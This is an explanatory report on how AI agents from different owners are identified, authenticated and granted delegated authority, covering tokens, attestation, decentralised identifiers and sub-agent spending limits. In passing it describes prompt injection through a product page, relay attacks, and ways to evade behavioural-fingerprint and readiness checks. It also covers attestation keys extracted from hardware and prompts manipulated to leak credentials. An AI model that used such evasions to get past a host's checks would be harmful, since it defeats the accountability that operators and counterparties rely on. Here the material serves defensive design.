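# Authentication and admission of AI agents in systems shared by many parties

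## What does it take for agents from different owners to share a system?

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that plans and acts through software tools, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), drawing on conversations with firms in mid-2026, found that most companies still use their agents internally or give them narrow customer-service jobs. But agents with different owners have begun to interact in marketplaces, payment networks and public directories. Mastercard's Agent Pay, for example, launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets some cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases. The people running such a shared system use authentication to establish which agent has arrived, and admission to decide whether, and on what terms, to let it in.

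Take a manufacturer that needs server hardware. It gives a purchasing agent a budget of $20,000 and sends it to an online marketplace where thousands of agents, none of which it has ever dealt with, buy and sell. Before the first bid, the marketplace has several things to find out:

- Which software is this? The model and the instructions around it shape how it will bargain.
- Which running copy is it? The manufacturer may have forty copies of the same agent bidding at once.
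- On whose authority does it act?
- What limits did that party set on spending, goods and time?
- Who pays if a bid turns out to be a mistake, or the goods never arrive?

In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar says that nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm who or what is behind an agent's transaction. Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards.

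The host system is the shared platform or network that agents ask to join, in this case the marketplace. The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent, and the principal is the one on whose behalf it acts. The operator and principal are often the same, but if the manufacturer rents its agent from a software supplier, the supplier is the operator and the manufacturer is the principal. A seller with a complaint may then have to deal with both, because the supplier may have misconfigured the agent, while the purchase binds the manufacturer.

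An agent can also pass one check and fail another. Identification gives the agent a name that distinguishes it from others. Authentication tests whether the agent presenting the name is the one it belongs to. Authorisation determines what an authenticated agent may do. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry separate questions about each of these. The host makes a further decision about whether to admit the agent. The purchasing agent may have a name, proof of it and a valid budget, and the marketplace may still turn it away because its operator has a bad record or refuses to leave a deposit.

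When an agent works for somebody else, authentication requires two separate checks, one on the agent's software and one on the human user, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. The paper also calls for a record of the user's intention to give the agent particular permissions. A service that checks only the user will log the agent's actions as if the user had taken them.

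### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

Nearly all methods for authenticating and admitting agents rely on pairs of cryptographic keys. An agent's software keeps the private key secret and gives out the matching public key. It computes a digital signature from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

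*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed design for agents that work across organisations, uses a simple form of the scheme. Each agent's identifier is a hash (a computed fingerprint) of its public key, so nobody can choose an identifier freely. The agent signs every request, and the receiving organisation rejects unsigned requests before any of its own agents runs. This defence stopped an outside attacker with no credentials every time. Without it, the attacker failed only 20% of the time, when the model happened to refuse.

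That is nearly true by construction, since the gate rejects everything unsigned. An attacker who has a key is harder to handle, and anyone can generate a new key pair in a fraction of a second. A signature can show that a message was signed with the same key as an earlier one, but not whose key it is.

Certificates fill part of that gap. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer that the checking party trusts, that a public key belongs to a particular party. A token specifies what its holder may do and usually expires soon. OAuth, the usual standard for tokens on the web, lets a calendar app access someone's account without the password. Anyone who obtains one of the simplest tokens can use it, including a thief, so stricter designs require a fresh signature at each use. Certificates and tokens are both credentials, which are digitally signed statements about an agent or its principal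 that others can check.

How much a credential proves depends on what the issuer checked. *Decentralised identifiers*, for instance, are names that do not depend on any one platform's accounts, which helps when two companies do not trust each other's login systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that these identifiers do not by themselves establish legal authority to act. They also do not by themselves show that an agent is unmodified since it received its credentials.

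### Four things "agent identity" can mean

A good deal of confusion comes from using one word for several objects. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish four.

| Kind of identity | What it picks out | Usual evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network: its learned weights, architecture and training history | A model card (the developer's description) or a hash of the weights | Until retraining |
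| Configured agent | One set-up of a model: standing instructions, persona, permitted tools | An agent card (a published self-description) or a hash of the instructions | A session or task |
| Running process | One execution, on one machine, under one account | A short-lived certificate or token | As long as the process, or less |
| Delegated authority | What a person or organisation has allowed the agent to do | An access token that leads back to that party | The term of the grant |

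The purchasing agent has all four at once, and evidence for one is poor evidence for another. A model card describes a model but doesn't prove that the manufacturer's agent runs it. A hash of the agent's standing instructions would show that they had not changed, but text planted in a seller's product page could still divert the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. A certificate for the running process can establish that a trusted program is at the other end of the connection, but not what it will do next. Delegated authority differs from the other three because a model, a configured agent or a process can each carry it. It also gets harder to check when the agent passes part of it to another agent.

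For the marketplace's list, the first two kinds identify the software, the third identifies the running copy, and the fourth identifies whose authority the agent acts under and what limits apply. None of them establishes who pays for a loss. An agent has no legal personality, so any claim must be made against a person or an organisation, and a delegation token can at best identify one. Whether that party must cover the loss depends on contract, deposit or law, and in April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents.

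### Why methods made for people fit badly

A person logs in with something they are, have or know, such as a fingerprint, a phone or a password. These methods all rely on the person having one body, which cannot be in two places at once and is recognisably the same next week. Agents have no such body, and this has practical consequences.

An operator can copy an agent's software image, model file or key as often as it likes, and no cryptographic check can tell the copies apart. Hundreds of copies can then run in parallel under one credential. If the marketplace enforces the manufacturer's $20,000 limit separately on each running copy, forty copies could commit $800,000 without any of them exceeding its limit. Giving each copy its own name does not solve this unless the host also knows that the names share an owner. Easy copying also helps a party pose as many unrelated participants, which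 is called a Sybil attack.

Agents can also change between checks. An operator can rewrite an agent's instructions or add a tool in the minutes between enrolment and the first bid, without changing the agent's key. Even an unmodified agent can respond to the same input with different actions, partly because models choose words with some randomness and partly because the surrounding context shifts. A host therefore cannot identify an agent by its behaviour, and an agent that behaved well in an entry test may not do so in the same situation later.

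Consent is also less clear when an agent acts for someone. A person who clicks "buy" gives a definite instruction that software can record, but an agent may have to work out what its principal wants from a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice with a spoken comment. South sees this ambiguity as a main reason for new methods of authentication and authorisation. Agents are also harder to deter. An employee who overspends can lose their job, but Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability do not work on agents, whose identities are transient. A penalty has to fall on somebody behind the agent, which gives the host another reason to find out who that is.

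Practice lags well behind this. In a 2026 survey by the software vendor Gravitee, which Otsuka and colleagues cite, 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities. The rest ran them on shared access keys (45.6%) or on credentials inherited from human staff. When agents share a key, nobody can tell from a log entry which agent acted, or which copy of it.

Researchers disagree about how far existing methods need replacing. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that agent identity needs designing from first principles because systems made for people cannot be extended to provide it. South argues that an agent calling an outside service is a client application, so years of experience with web and mobile logins offer a sound starting point. The two positions are probably closer than they sound. Otsuka and colleagues rate one existing family of standards, made for identifying running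 software rather than users, as ready for production. Both works also find that the serious problems arise when an agent enters an organisation that does not control the machines the agent runs on and has no prior reason to trust whoever vouches for it.

### Three settings, and what a host can enforce in each

In work for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the research organisation Gradient Institute sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

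In the simplest setting, one organisation governs every agent. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent talks only to its own stock-control agent, the manufacturer can set both agents' permissions, read both logs, test the two together and switch either off. Much of the official work starts with this setting. The NIST project that Booth and colleagues proposed concentrates on agents inside enterprises and initially excludes external agents from untrusted sources. The project is also at an early stage. In November 2026 its page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for Super Intelligence, is its new label for AI), still carried a request for comments.

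The marketplace belongs to the second setting, in which several organisations share agreed rules. The members negotiate these rules or, as in most marketplaces, one mediating party sets them. The contractual rules cover obligations, liability and disputes, and the technical rules cover message formats, shared identity records and monitoring. Under these rules, a host can require that every agent be traceable to a principal others can verify, that members sign records of their agents' actions, and that they take part in joint testing. It can also suspend an agent whose trading looks wrong. The host cannot see the inner workings of a member's agent or the member's internal controls.

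Reid and colleagues illustrate that blind spot with their own example of a purchasing agent. The buyer meant to set a $10,000 limit but typed $20,000, then corrected the figure in its internal access system during negotiations. The agent had checked its authority only once, at the start, and closed a deal above the corrected limit. Every credential looked valid to the marketplace. The buyer's practical remedy was the dispute process, but the marketplace could have prevented the loss by requiring the agent to reconfirm its authority before committing, or by holding the deal for a cooling-off period.

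In the third setting, no one governs the whole system. Agents meet over the open internet, and each organisation can enforce rules only on its own agents and on those seeking access to its systems. Groups may adopt common identity standards, but they cannot compel others to do so, and an agent that cheats under one name can return under another. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as potentially hostile. A company can limit its own agent's powers so tightly that little can go wrong, or it can leave them broad and rely on shared registries and credentials that are still immature.

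A host that publishes terms of use is still in the third setting, not the second, if it cannot authenticate its participants or rely on them to keep to the terms. Open registration can put a host in this position. The Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, has used a procedure that lets any program register and receive credentials automatically. South warns that a public version of this procedure produces large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable party. These clients can authenticate with the credentials they received, but the host still has nobody to bill or sue.

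A host can also end up with agents in its system without having chosen to admit them. Some agents sign their requests, but others work through a customer's ordinary browser or app session. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, Loosemore (2026) warns that a service may be unable to tell these agents from the customer. For agents that declare themselves, Loosemore proposes checking the operator's signature, then checking that the person's permission covers the exact action and is still in force. The remaining safeguards apply to the action itself, so they work whether or not the software has declared itself: a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person before anything unusual or irreversible, a receipt, and a way to undo the result.

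## How does an agent prove which software it is and who runs it?

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent finds suitable servers at a dealer that the manufacturer has never traded with. The dealer uses a sales agent of its own, and before quoting a price, that agent needs evidence that the enquiry comes from the manufacturer. It can get the evidence through a challenge and response. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, give a full procedure for agents that have no login service in common:

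1. The sales agent picks a random number it has never used before, called a nonce, and sends it as a challenge.
2. The purchasing agent puts the nonce and its credentials into a message, signs the message with its private key and sends it back.
3. The sales agent looks up the public key listed under the purchasing agent's name and checks the signature. This stops an impersonator who knows the name but does not have the private key.
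4. It checks that the message contains the nonce it has just sent. This stops a replay, in which an eavesdropper records one successful exchange and sends the same answer again later.
5. It checks that it trusts the issuer of each credential and that the issuer's signature is valid. This stops an attacker who writes a credential of its own or alters a genuine one.
6. It checks that each credential names the purchasing agent and has not expired. This stops a thief who presents a stolen credential under another name.

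If the purchasing agent wants the same assurance about the dealer, the two repeat the exchange with the roles reversed.

A thief who copies the credential therefore gains nothing without the private key. Many services still rely on fixed API keys, which are in effect passwords for software, so a thief needs only a copy of the key. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) advises against using them for agents because they carry no identity, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards.

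The six steps leave room for a relay attack. A dishonest trader could present the dealer's nonce to the purchasing agent as the trader's own challenge, then hand the signed answer to the dealer. The nonce is fresh and the signature is genuine, so the dealer takes the trader for the manufacturer. Xu and colleagues describe a signed message that contains the nonce and the credentials, but they mention no recipient. If the purchasing agent also signed the name of the party it meant to answer, the dealer would see the trader's name and refuse. Kasselman and colleagues recommend this kind of restriction, along with short lifetimes and signatures that cover the particular request.

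Most ways of authenticating agents are variations on this exchange. They differ mainly in who issues the credential and what that issuer checked first.

### Short-lived credentials for running software

Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a *workload*, the industry's term for a running piece of software. Many companies already identify their workloads with SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). SPIFFE gives each workload a name inside its organisation's "trust domain" and a credential that ties the name to a key. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) working group is writing internet standards based on the same model.

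When the purchasing agent starts up, the manufacturer's identity system collects evidence about it, such as which machine it runs on and which platform launched it. If the evidence satisfies the manufacturer's policy, the system issues a certificate and a new key pair, and replaces both before the certificate expires. Someone who steals a key can use it only until its certificate expires, so the manufacturer has less need to cancel credentials by hand.

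The agent can present its certificate through mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic, and normally only the website has to prove its identity. In mutual TLS, both ends present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys while setting up the connection. This ties the proof to that connection, so a trader in the middle cannot reuse it in another.

A successful check shows the dealer that the manufacturer's identity system recognised the process at the other end. This is good evidence of who runs the agent but weaker evidence of which software it is, because the dealer has to trust the manufacturer about what its system checked. SPIFFE's checks also usually cover the machine and the container (the sealed package in which the program runs), not the model.

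The dealer also needs to know which keys the manufacturer's issuer uses. Inside one company an administrator configures this once, but the method for companies that don't know each other is unfinished. According to the IETF minutes, two participants at the WIMSE group's meeting in July 2026 proposed a way to look up another organisation's trust domain, which the group's architecture had left out. Otsuka and colleagues rated this family of standards ready for production. That seems right for SPIFFE within a company, but the WIMSE documents, which matter more between companies, were still drafts in July.

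Mutual TLS also has trouble with the load balancers and gateways that large services put in front of their systems. These often end the encrypted connection and open a new one behind it, so the sales agent sees the gateway's identity instead of the purchasing agent's. WIMSE puts the proof in the message instead. With each request, the agent sends a *proof token*, a short signed message containing the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the agent's identity credential. Gateways can pass the token along unchanged. But because the token isn't tied to one connection, the receiver has to check the recipient to rule out relays and the number to rule out replays.

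### Signed web requests

An agent can also sign the web request directly. The HTTP Message Signatures standard lets the sender choose which parts of a request to sign. A signature over only the path ("order 4471") doesn't protect the destination or the method, which specifies whether to read the order or delete it. WIMSE's version therefore requires the signature to cover the method, the path, a hash of the content and the agent's identity token.

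Replies need protection too, because someone who intercepts traffic could attach a signed reply to a different request, so that the dealer's "in stock" for cables appears to answer a question about servers. In July the WIMSE editors added a fix, in which the dealer copies the nonce from the request into the signature on its reply. Signing replies is optional, though, and one participant asked whether an attacker could strip the signature off. Yaron Sheffer, one of the editors, answered that this depends on how each service is set up. A purchasing agent that accepts unsigned replies gets no protection from the fix.

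Web Bot Auth, another IETF effort, uses HTTP Message Signatures for bots and agents that visit public websites. The operator publishes its public keys at a known place on its own web domain, and the agent's requests point to them. The site fetches the key and checks the signature, without needing an account or any earlier contact. A valid signature shows that the request was signed with a key published by whoever controls the domain. This is useful when the site already knows the domain, but much less useful when the domain is newly registered and unfamiliar. The signature also gives no evidence about which model or instructions the agent is using.

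Sheffer told the July meeting that the WIMSE profile was not aligned with Web Bot Auth, although both build on the same standard. An agent that deals with both business partners and public websites may therefore have to sign its requests in two ways.

The Coalition for Secure AI's industry guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), describes two ways an organisation can handle outside agents. The organisation can enrol them in advance, which gives strong guarantees but takes effort, or it can check short-lived signed claims on every request. For unknown agents, the Coalition recommends combining those claims with cautious defaults such as read-only access.

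### Decentralised identifiers and what they cost

An operator itself creates a decentralised identifier (DID) for its agent from a key pair. Anyone can look up the DID to find a small public document with the agent's current keys and contact address. Separate issuers then vouch for the agent in a standard format called a *verifiable credential*.

In Xu and colleagues' AgentDID system, the operator records the agent's identifier on the Ethereum blockchain and generates two key pairs. The agent uses an operational key for everyday signing. An administrative key, which the agent never needs, controls changes to the public document. If an attacker steals the operational key, the operator can replace it without changing the agent's identifier.

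Before signing, an issuer can establish who made the agent by looking for the operator's identifier on a website with verified ownership and asking the operator for a signed statement. It sends test queries to check the agent's tools. To check the model, it sends a new prompt and looks in the reply for a watermark, a statistical pattern that some developers can build into generated text and that anyone can detect with public information. This works only for watermarked models, and a dishonest operator could forward the test prompt to the right model but use a cheaper one for its other work.

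In tests by Xu and colleagues on an Ethereum test network, registering an identifier took 15.37 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 at average prices for the year to November 2025. Each authentication took about 6.5 seconds, most of it spent waiting for blockchain lookups. Two further checks on the agent's current condition brought the whole exchange to about 13.5 seconds. These delays and fees would matter little for a $20,000 hardware order, but they would be a heavy burden for agents that trade data for fractions of a cent, or for an operator that starts a new agent, with a new identifier, for every task.

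As the number of pairs rose from one to fifty, the time per exchange stayed about the same and completed exchanges rose from 0.07 to 3.25 a second. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the design can support large populations of agents. Fifty pairs is a small test of this, particularly when the agents spend most of their time waiting for outside services, and it doesn't show at what point those services would become the bottleneck.

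The two extra checks are meant to cover what a fixed credential cannot. In one, the verifier sets a small task with a time limit, such as summarising a passage, fetching the date and computing a hash of the text. In the other, both agents hash their conversation so far and compare the results. Xu and colleagues offer a proof that an attacker has only a negligible chance of faking either check. But they define readiness as whatever the verifier can observe from outside, so an agent could pass the first check by giving the task to a more capable agent and returning its answer. An agent that has saved the conversation could pass the second by hashing the saved copy, regardless of what is in its working memory. The checks should be good at catching an overloaded service or a lost conversation, but they are much weaker against an agent whose operator wants to deceive.

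### One name for the software, or one for each running copy

Each of these methods attaches a key to a name but leaves open what the name refers to. Under OAuth, a platform registers once with an outside service and gets a single client identifier. In a July draft, McGuinness (2026) describes how an agent platform runs many copies at once under that identifier, one for each user session or task. Because the outside service receives only the platform's name, it cannot single out a copy that starts placing absurd orders, and may have to block all of them.

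The OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed the problem in a joint session at the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco in November 2026. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, the digital identity consultant Flanagan (2026) observes that people in the field have often failed to distinguish the identity of a piece of software from that of one running instance. If an agent starts a sub-agent to do part of its work, for example, it isn't obvious what the service at the other end needs to know about the sub-agent.

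Several drafts give each instance a name of its own:

- The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* defines a signed statement that identifies one running instance and travels alongside the ordinary client identifier. The draft has since expired.
- Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication*, have each instance present a signed attestation tied to its own key.
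- Campbell (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, a draft whose co-authors include staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, has the platform give each agent an identifier that it never reassigns. An outside service decides once whether to trust the platform's signature. After that it does not turn an agent away merely for being new, and its own policy determines what the agent may do.

Naming each instance is useful because the dealer can stop one faulty copy, and the dealer's log shows which copy placed which order. But the platform assigns the names, and a careless or dishonest platform can give one copy several names or let several copies share one. The dealer has no independent way to count the copies. The name of the software or its operator is more useful for deciding whether to trust a product at all, since a new instance has no history.

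Most proposals therefore include both. Notes from a June OAuth meeting (IETF, 2026) record a suggestion to fold agent identity into WIMSE's identifiers "and be done", followed by the point that an instance needs a separate identifier from its class. The Coalition for Secure AI asks for one identity for each running instance and another that lasts for the agent's whole life. Kasselman and colleagues instead require exactly one identifier for each agent. Under that rule, the manufacturer's forty bidding copies could have one identifier or forty, depending on whether each copy counts as a separate agent.

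Sub-agents make the choice more pressing. At the July WIMSE meeting, Karthik Rampalli described systems in which a coordinating agent starts several helpers that all use its credentials, so every request appears to come from the coordinator. Another participant wondered how the helpers could share a credential that requires proof of a private key. They can if they also share the key, or if the coordinator signs whatever they send it. Giving each helper its own key would let the log show which one made each request, but would require issuing many more credentials.

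Flanagan worries mainly about privacy. A service that can connect an agent's requests over time, or compare identifiers with other services, may learn a great deal about the agent's user. An agent booking a flight might reveal its user's medical condition, budget and plan to keep a job interview secret from an employer. If an agent uses a new name for each task, observers can connect less of its activity than if it had a permanent name, but a host also has less to base a reputation on. Flanagan notes that a service can often establish that an agent has authority for an action without learning who granted it.

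People also disagree about whether agents count as workloads. In the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting, the editors of the Kasselman draft argue that AI is software, that much of what it needs already exists, and that identity has to come before authorisation. In July one participant objected that the draft conflated different definitions, and another doubted that a program with only a client identifier and a secret is a workload. The draft's supporters seem to have prevailed, since Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, lists the work, now called AIMS (AI Identity Management System), among the WIMSE group's own drafts. That settles where the standards work happens more than it answers the second objection, because many agents do run on little more than a client identifier and a secret.

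### Attestation: evidence from the hardware

So far the dealer has had to accept somebody's word about what software the manufacturer is running. Attestation replaces part of that word with evidence from the machine. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that keeps a program's memory separate from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. A typical exchange runs as follows:

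1. As the agent's program loads, the hardware computes a hash of the code, called a measurement. Changing even one character of the code gives a different measurement.
2. The program generates a key pair inside the protected area and keeps the private key there.
3. The dealer sends a nonce.
4. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement, the nonce and the agent's public key. It signs with a key of its own, which the chip's manufacturer has certified.
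5. The dealer checks the chip maker's certificate and the nonce, then compares the measurement with a value it has approved.
6. If everything matches, the dealer accepts messages signed with the agent's key as coming from that program.

The attestation statement has to include the agent's key. Otherwise an operator could run the approved program on one machine and use the genuine statement from it to vouch for a modified agent elsewhere. A version of this problem came up at the July WIMSE meeting, where Tirumaleswar Reddy presented a draft that puts attestation evidence in the headers of web requests, because evidence exchanged while setting up a TLS connection goes no further than the first gateway. A participant objected that the evidence must be tied to the session and pointed to a known vulnerability of this type. Reddy replied that every request has a unique nonce. A nonce shows that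 the evidence is recent, but it does not by itself show that the request came from the machine that produced the evidence.

Somebody also has to decide which measurements to approve. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes a signed manifest for agents that do riskier work, listing the code's hash, its version and who signed it. A checking service compares the manifest with the software that has loaded, and an agent that fails the comparison loses access to high-impact actions. This is manageable within one company, but a dealer with thousands of customers would need an up-to-date manifest for each customer's agent, and every software update changes the hash. Many operators would also be reluctant to let outsiders inspect their code. Without an inspection, the dealer can confirm that the program is the one on the list but can't judge its quality.

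The hardware can also be attacked. In 2025 several research groups showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protection by placing a cheap device between the processor and its memory. In some of these attacks they recovered the keys that sign attestations, and anyone with such a key can produce a valid attestation for software that isn't running. Chip makers generally don't promise that their hardware will resist such attacks. That is reasonable when a company rents machines from a large cloud provider and trusts the provider's staff. But the protection helps the dealer much less if the manufacturer keeps the server in its own building, because the party the dealer wants to check then has physical access.

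Attestation can also miss the model. Many agents are small programs that send text to a model on another company's servers. Measuring the agent's machine covers only the program, not the model that makes the decisions, unless the model's provider also attests its servers.

Even a complete measurement of an agent's code and model covers only what was present when the hardware made the measurement. It does not protect against prompt injection from a page or message that the agent reads later.

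### Recognising a model by its fingerprint

A host without access to such hardware could try to recognise the model in other ways. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework called ABCD, which combines an algorithmic fingerprint, a behavioural fingerprint, a cryptographic identity and a record of who owns the agent and what it may do. ABCD leaves out trusted hardware so that it can work on any machine.

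The algorithmic fingerprint is mainly a hash of the model's weights, which the operator records on a blockchain. All copies of the same release have the same hash, so it can separate agents by release but cannot distinguish between agents running the same one. The dealer also cannot recompute the hash, because operators do not share their models' weights. Ramil and colleagues therefore have the host record measurements of the agent's behaviour, such as response time and how often it refuses requests, and compare them with the agent's normal range.

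They prove that the host will detect a swapped model if the swap moves at least one of these measurements outside its allowed range, which follows almost directly from their definition of detection. They also state the more useful converse, that a swap goes unnoticed if it keeps every measurement within range. In their example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, and the host allows a difference of three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A response time of 280 milliseconds therefore raises an alarm, but 230 does not.

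A busy network could also push the response time to 280 milliseconds, and an operator who knows the limits can add a delay to a faster substitute model until it looks normal. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error. They suggest monitoring more kinds of behaviour and setting the limits statistically, which makes evasion harder but requires the operator to disclose more. A competitor might work out a trading strategy from those records. The paper gives a worked example but doesn't test the method on real agents, so nobody yet knows how often it would catch a swap or raise a false alarm. For now, a behavioural fingerprint is better used as a reason to investigate an agent than as proof of what it is.

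### What organisations actually do

Ordinary practice is a long way behind all this. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals for a report by Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*. The respondents described how their organisations represent an agent when it takes an action, and many use several methods at once. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* gives the figures:

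| How the organisation represents an agent | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| An identity of the agent's own | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Not sure | 12% |

The first row is encouraging because SPIFFE and WIMSE build on workload identities, though the survey's category includes any application account, so an organisation can tick it without using short-lived credentials or giving each copy of an agent its own key. The shared accounts and borrowed human identities are more serious because they make it hard to trace an action to one agent.

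Setting up authentication and credentials for a typical agent takes one to ten days of engineering work at 43% of the organisations, and 32% of respondents did not know how long it takes. Shared accounts are probably attractive partly because they avoid this work, since somebody has already set them up.

The survey warrants some caution, partly because its sample is small. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions* discloses that the software company Aembit commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Aembit sells identity management for AI agents, so it benefits if buyers think that existing arrangements are poor. However, the result on shared credentials is close to that of the Gravitee survey, which also came from a vendor.

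Its questions also deal mostly with agents inside a company, where the most common targets are internal applications. A company that lets its agents use an employee's login internally has no better credential to show a dealer. 81% of respondents agreed that someone could manipulate an agent's prompts to make it reveal credentials. An operator can reduce that risk by keeping the private key where the model cannot read it, in ordinary code that signs on the agent's behalf. A manipulated agent could still have that code sign the wrong order, but it could not reveal the key.

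## How does an agent prove that someone authorised it?

A seller may know whose agent it is dealing with but not whether anyone allowed that agent to buy. Suppose an office manager lets an agent spend $500 on chairs by Friday. The easiest way for the manager to arrange this is to give the agent their password for a furniture shop. The shop then sees an ordinary login, and the agent can do anything the manager can, including ordering desks next month.

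NIST's *Back to the Future* reports that people commonly share both personal and work credentials with agents. Companies can give their own agents separate credentials, but a shop has little control over how its customers' agents log in. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

The alternative is delegation, in which the agent presents its own identity along with a signed grant from the manager. South explains that the resulting token identifies both the person who gave the authority and the agent using it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed using three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token refers to both and sets the limits. With either design, the shop can block the agent without locking out the manager, and the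 manager can cancel the grant without changing a password.

### One delegation, step by step

OAuth already supports this kind of grant. It relies on an *authorisation server*, a service that checks who the user is and issues tokens. For an agent acting for a person, Kasselman and colleagues recommend OAuth's authorisation code flow:

1. The agent sends the manager's browser to the authorisation server with a request that lists the permissions it wants.
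2. The manager logs in there, preferably with a passkey, and approves the request. The agent never sees the login details.
3. The server sends the browser back to the agent with a short-lived code.
4. The agent sends the code directly to the server and authenticates itself with its own workload credential.
5. The server returns an access token, which the agent attaches to its requests to the shop.

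A thief might intercept the code in step 3 and try to redeem it before the agent does. To prevent this, the agent generates a secret before step 1 and at first sends the server only a hash of it. The agent must send the secret itself in step 4, so only the program that started the exchange can finish it. This addition is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange).

The token names the manager as its subject, the agent as the client and the shop as the audience, meaning the only service that should accept it. It also has an expiry time and a *scope*, usually a short label such as "purchase", which is too coarse to express "$500 on chairs by Friday". The Rich Authorization Requests extension lets the agent ask for permissions with separate fields for the goods and the amount.

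### Passing authority on

The agent may delegate some of the buying to a more specialised sub-agent. If it hands over its own token, the sub-agent gets all of the agent's authority.

OAuth Token Exchange avoids this. The agent sends its token to the authorisation server and asks for a new one for the sub-agent. The new token still has the manager as its subject, but its "actor" field names the sub-agent, and a second actor field nested inside the first names the agent that passed the authority on. Each further delegation adds another level of nesting. Under the standard, the shop bases its decision on the subject and the current actor, and treats the earlier actors as information only. The earlier actors' names are therefore more useful for tracing a bad order than for stopping it.

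Each handover may narrow the authority but never widen it, a rule known as *scope attenuation*. A sub-agent's token may permit only actions that the agent's own token permits. With token exchange, the authorisation server can enforce this by comparing each request with the agent's token. South points out that central control also makes cancellation simpler, but every handover then has to wait for the server.

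Other token formats let an agent narrow its authority offline. In one of them, the Macaroon, the issuer uses a secret key k to compute a tag, t₀ = H(k, identifier), where H is a keyed hash. To add a restriction, the agent computes t₁ = H(t₀, "at most $300") and passes the restriction and t₁, but not t₀, to the sub-agent. The sub-agent can add further restrictions in the same way, but it cannot remove one, because it cannot feasibly reverse the hash to recover t₀ from t₁. A verifier that has k recomputes all the tags and checks that the last one matches. A related format, the Biscuit, uses public-key signatures, so verifiers don't need the issuer's secret key.

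### Two valid grants of $300

Suppose the agent sends one sub-agent to office suppliers and another to second-hand dealers, and gives each a token for up to $300 of chairs by Friday. Both tokens are narrower than the original $500 grant. Each sub-agent then buys $300 of chairs. The manager has spent $600, even though both sub-agents stayed within their limits and the sellers made all their checks.

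| What a seller would like to know | Can it tell from the token alone? |
|---|---|
| Did an issuer it trusts sign the token? | Yes |
| Is the token meant for this seller and still in date? | Yes |
| Does it cover chairs at this price? | Yes, if it contains structured permissions |
| Was each grant no wider than the one before? | Only if it also contains the earlier limits; actor fields contain just names |
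| Has this sub-agent already spent some of its $300? | No |
| Is another sub-agent drawing on the same $500? | No |

The narrowing rule applies to each grant separately, but the manager cares about total spending. If an agent with a budget of B sets limits for n sub-agents, the rule requires only that each limit be at most B. The rule alone therefore permits total spending of up to nB, which is the same problem as the forty purchasing copies that each had a $20,000 limit.

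The agent could divide the money in advance, with $300 for one sub-agent and $200 for the other. But someone has to record the first grant, because a later request for another $300 looks valid on its own. An authorisation server can keep that record during token exchange, but nobody keeps it when the agent narrows a token offline. A fixed split can also leave money unspent, since the sub-agent with $200 has to pass up a good set at $240 even if the other has spent only $100. And unless something counts purchases, a sub-agent can spend its full allowance at one seller and again at another that accepts the same token.

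A shared running account handles all of these cases. It starts at $500, and each seller reserves the price from it before completing a sale. The first reservation of $300 leaves $200, so the second request for $300 fails. The account has to check the balance and subtract the price in one indivisible step, or both sellers could read $500 at the same moment and complete their sales. It also has to return the money if a sale is not completed.

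Every purchase then depends on a service that the sellers can reach and agree to use. South suggests limiting how many times an agent may use a credential, mainly to contain the damage when cancellation is slow. This also helps, but a single-use limit requires a shared counter if more than one seller accepts the credential.

### Consent to a particular purchase

A payment system is well suited to keeping the running account because it already handles the money. Several schemes now also try to link each payment to evidence that a person agreed to it.

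Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called *mandates*. As South describes it, the manager first signs an intent mandate containing the instruction to buy chairs for up to $500 by Friday. When the agent finds a suitable set, the manager approves that specific purchase by signing a cart mandate. For tasks the manager has authorised in advance, the agent can produce the cart mandate itself, provided the purchase meets the conditions exactly.

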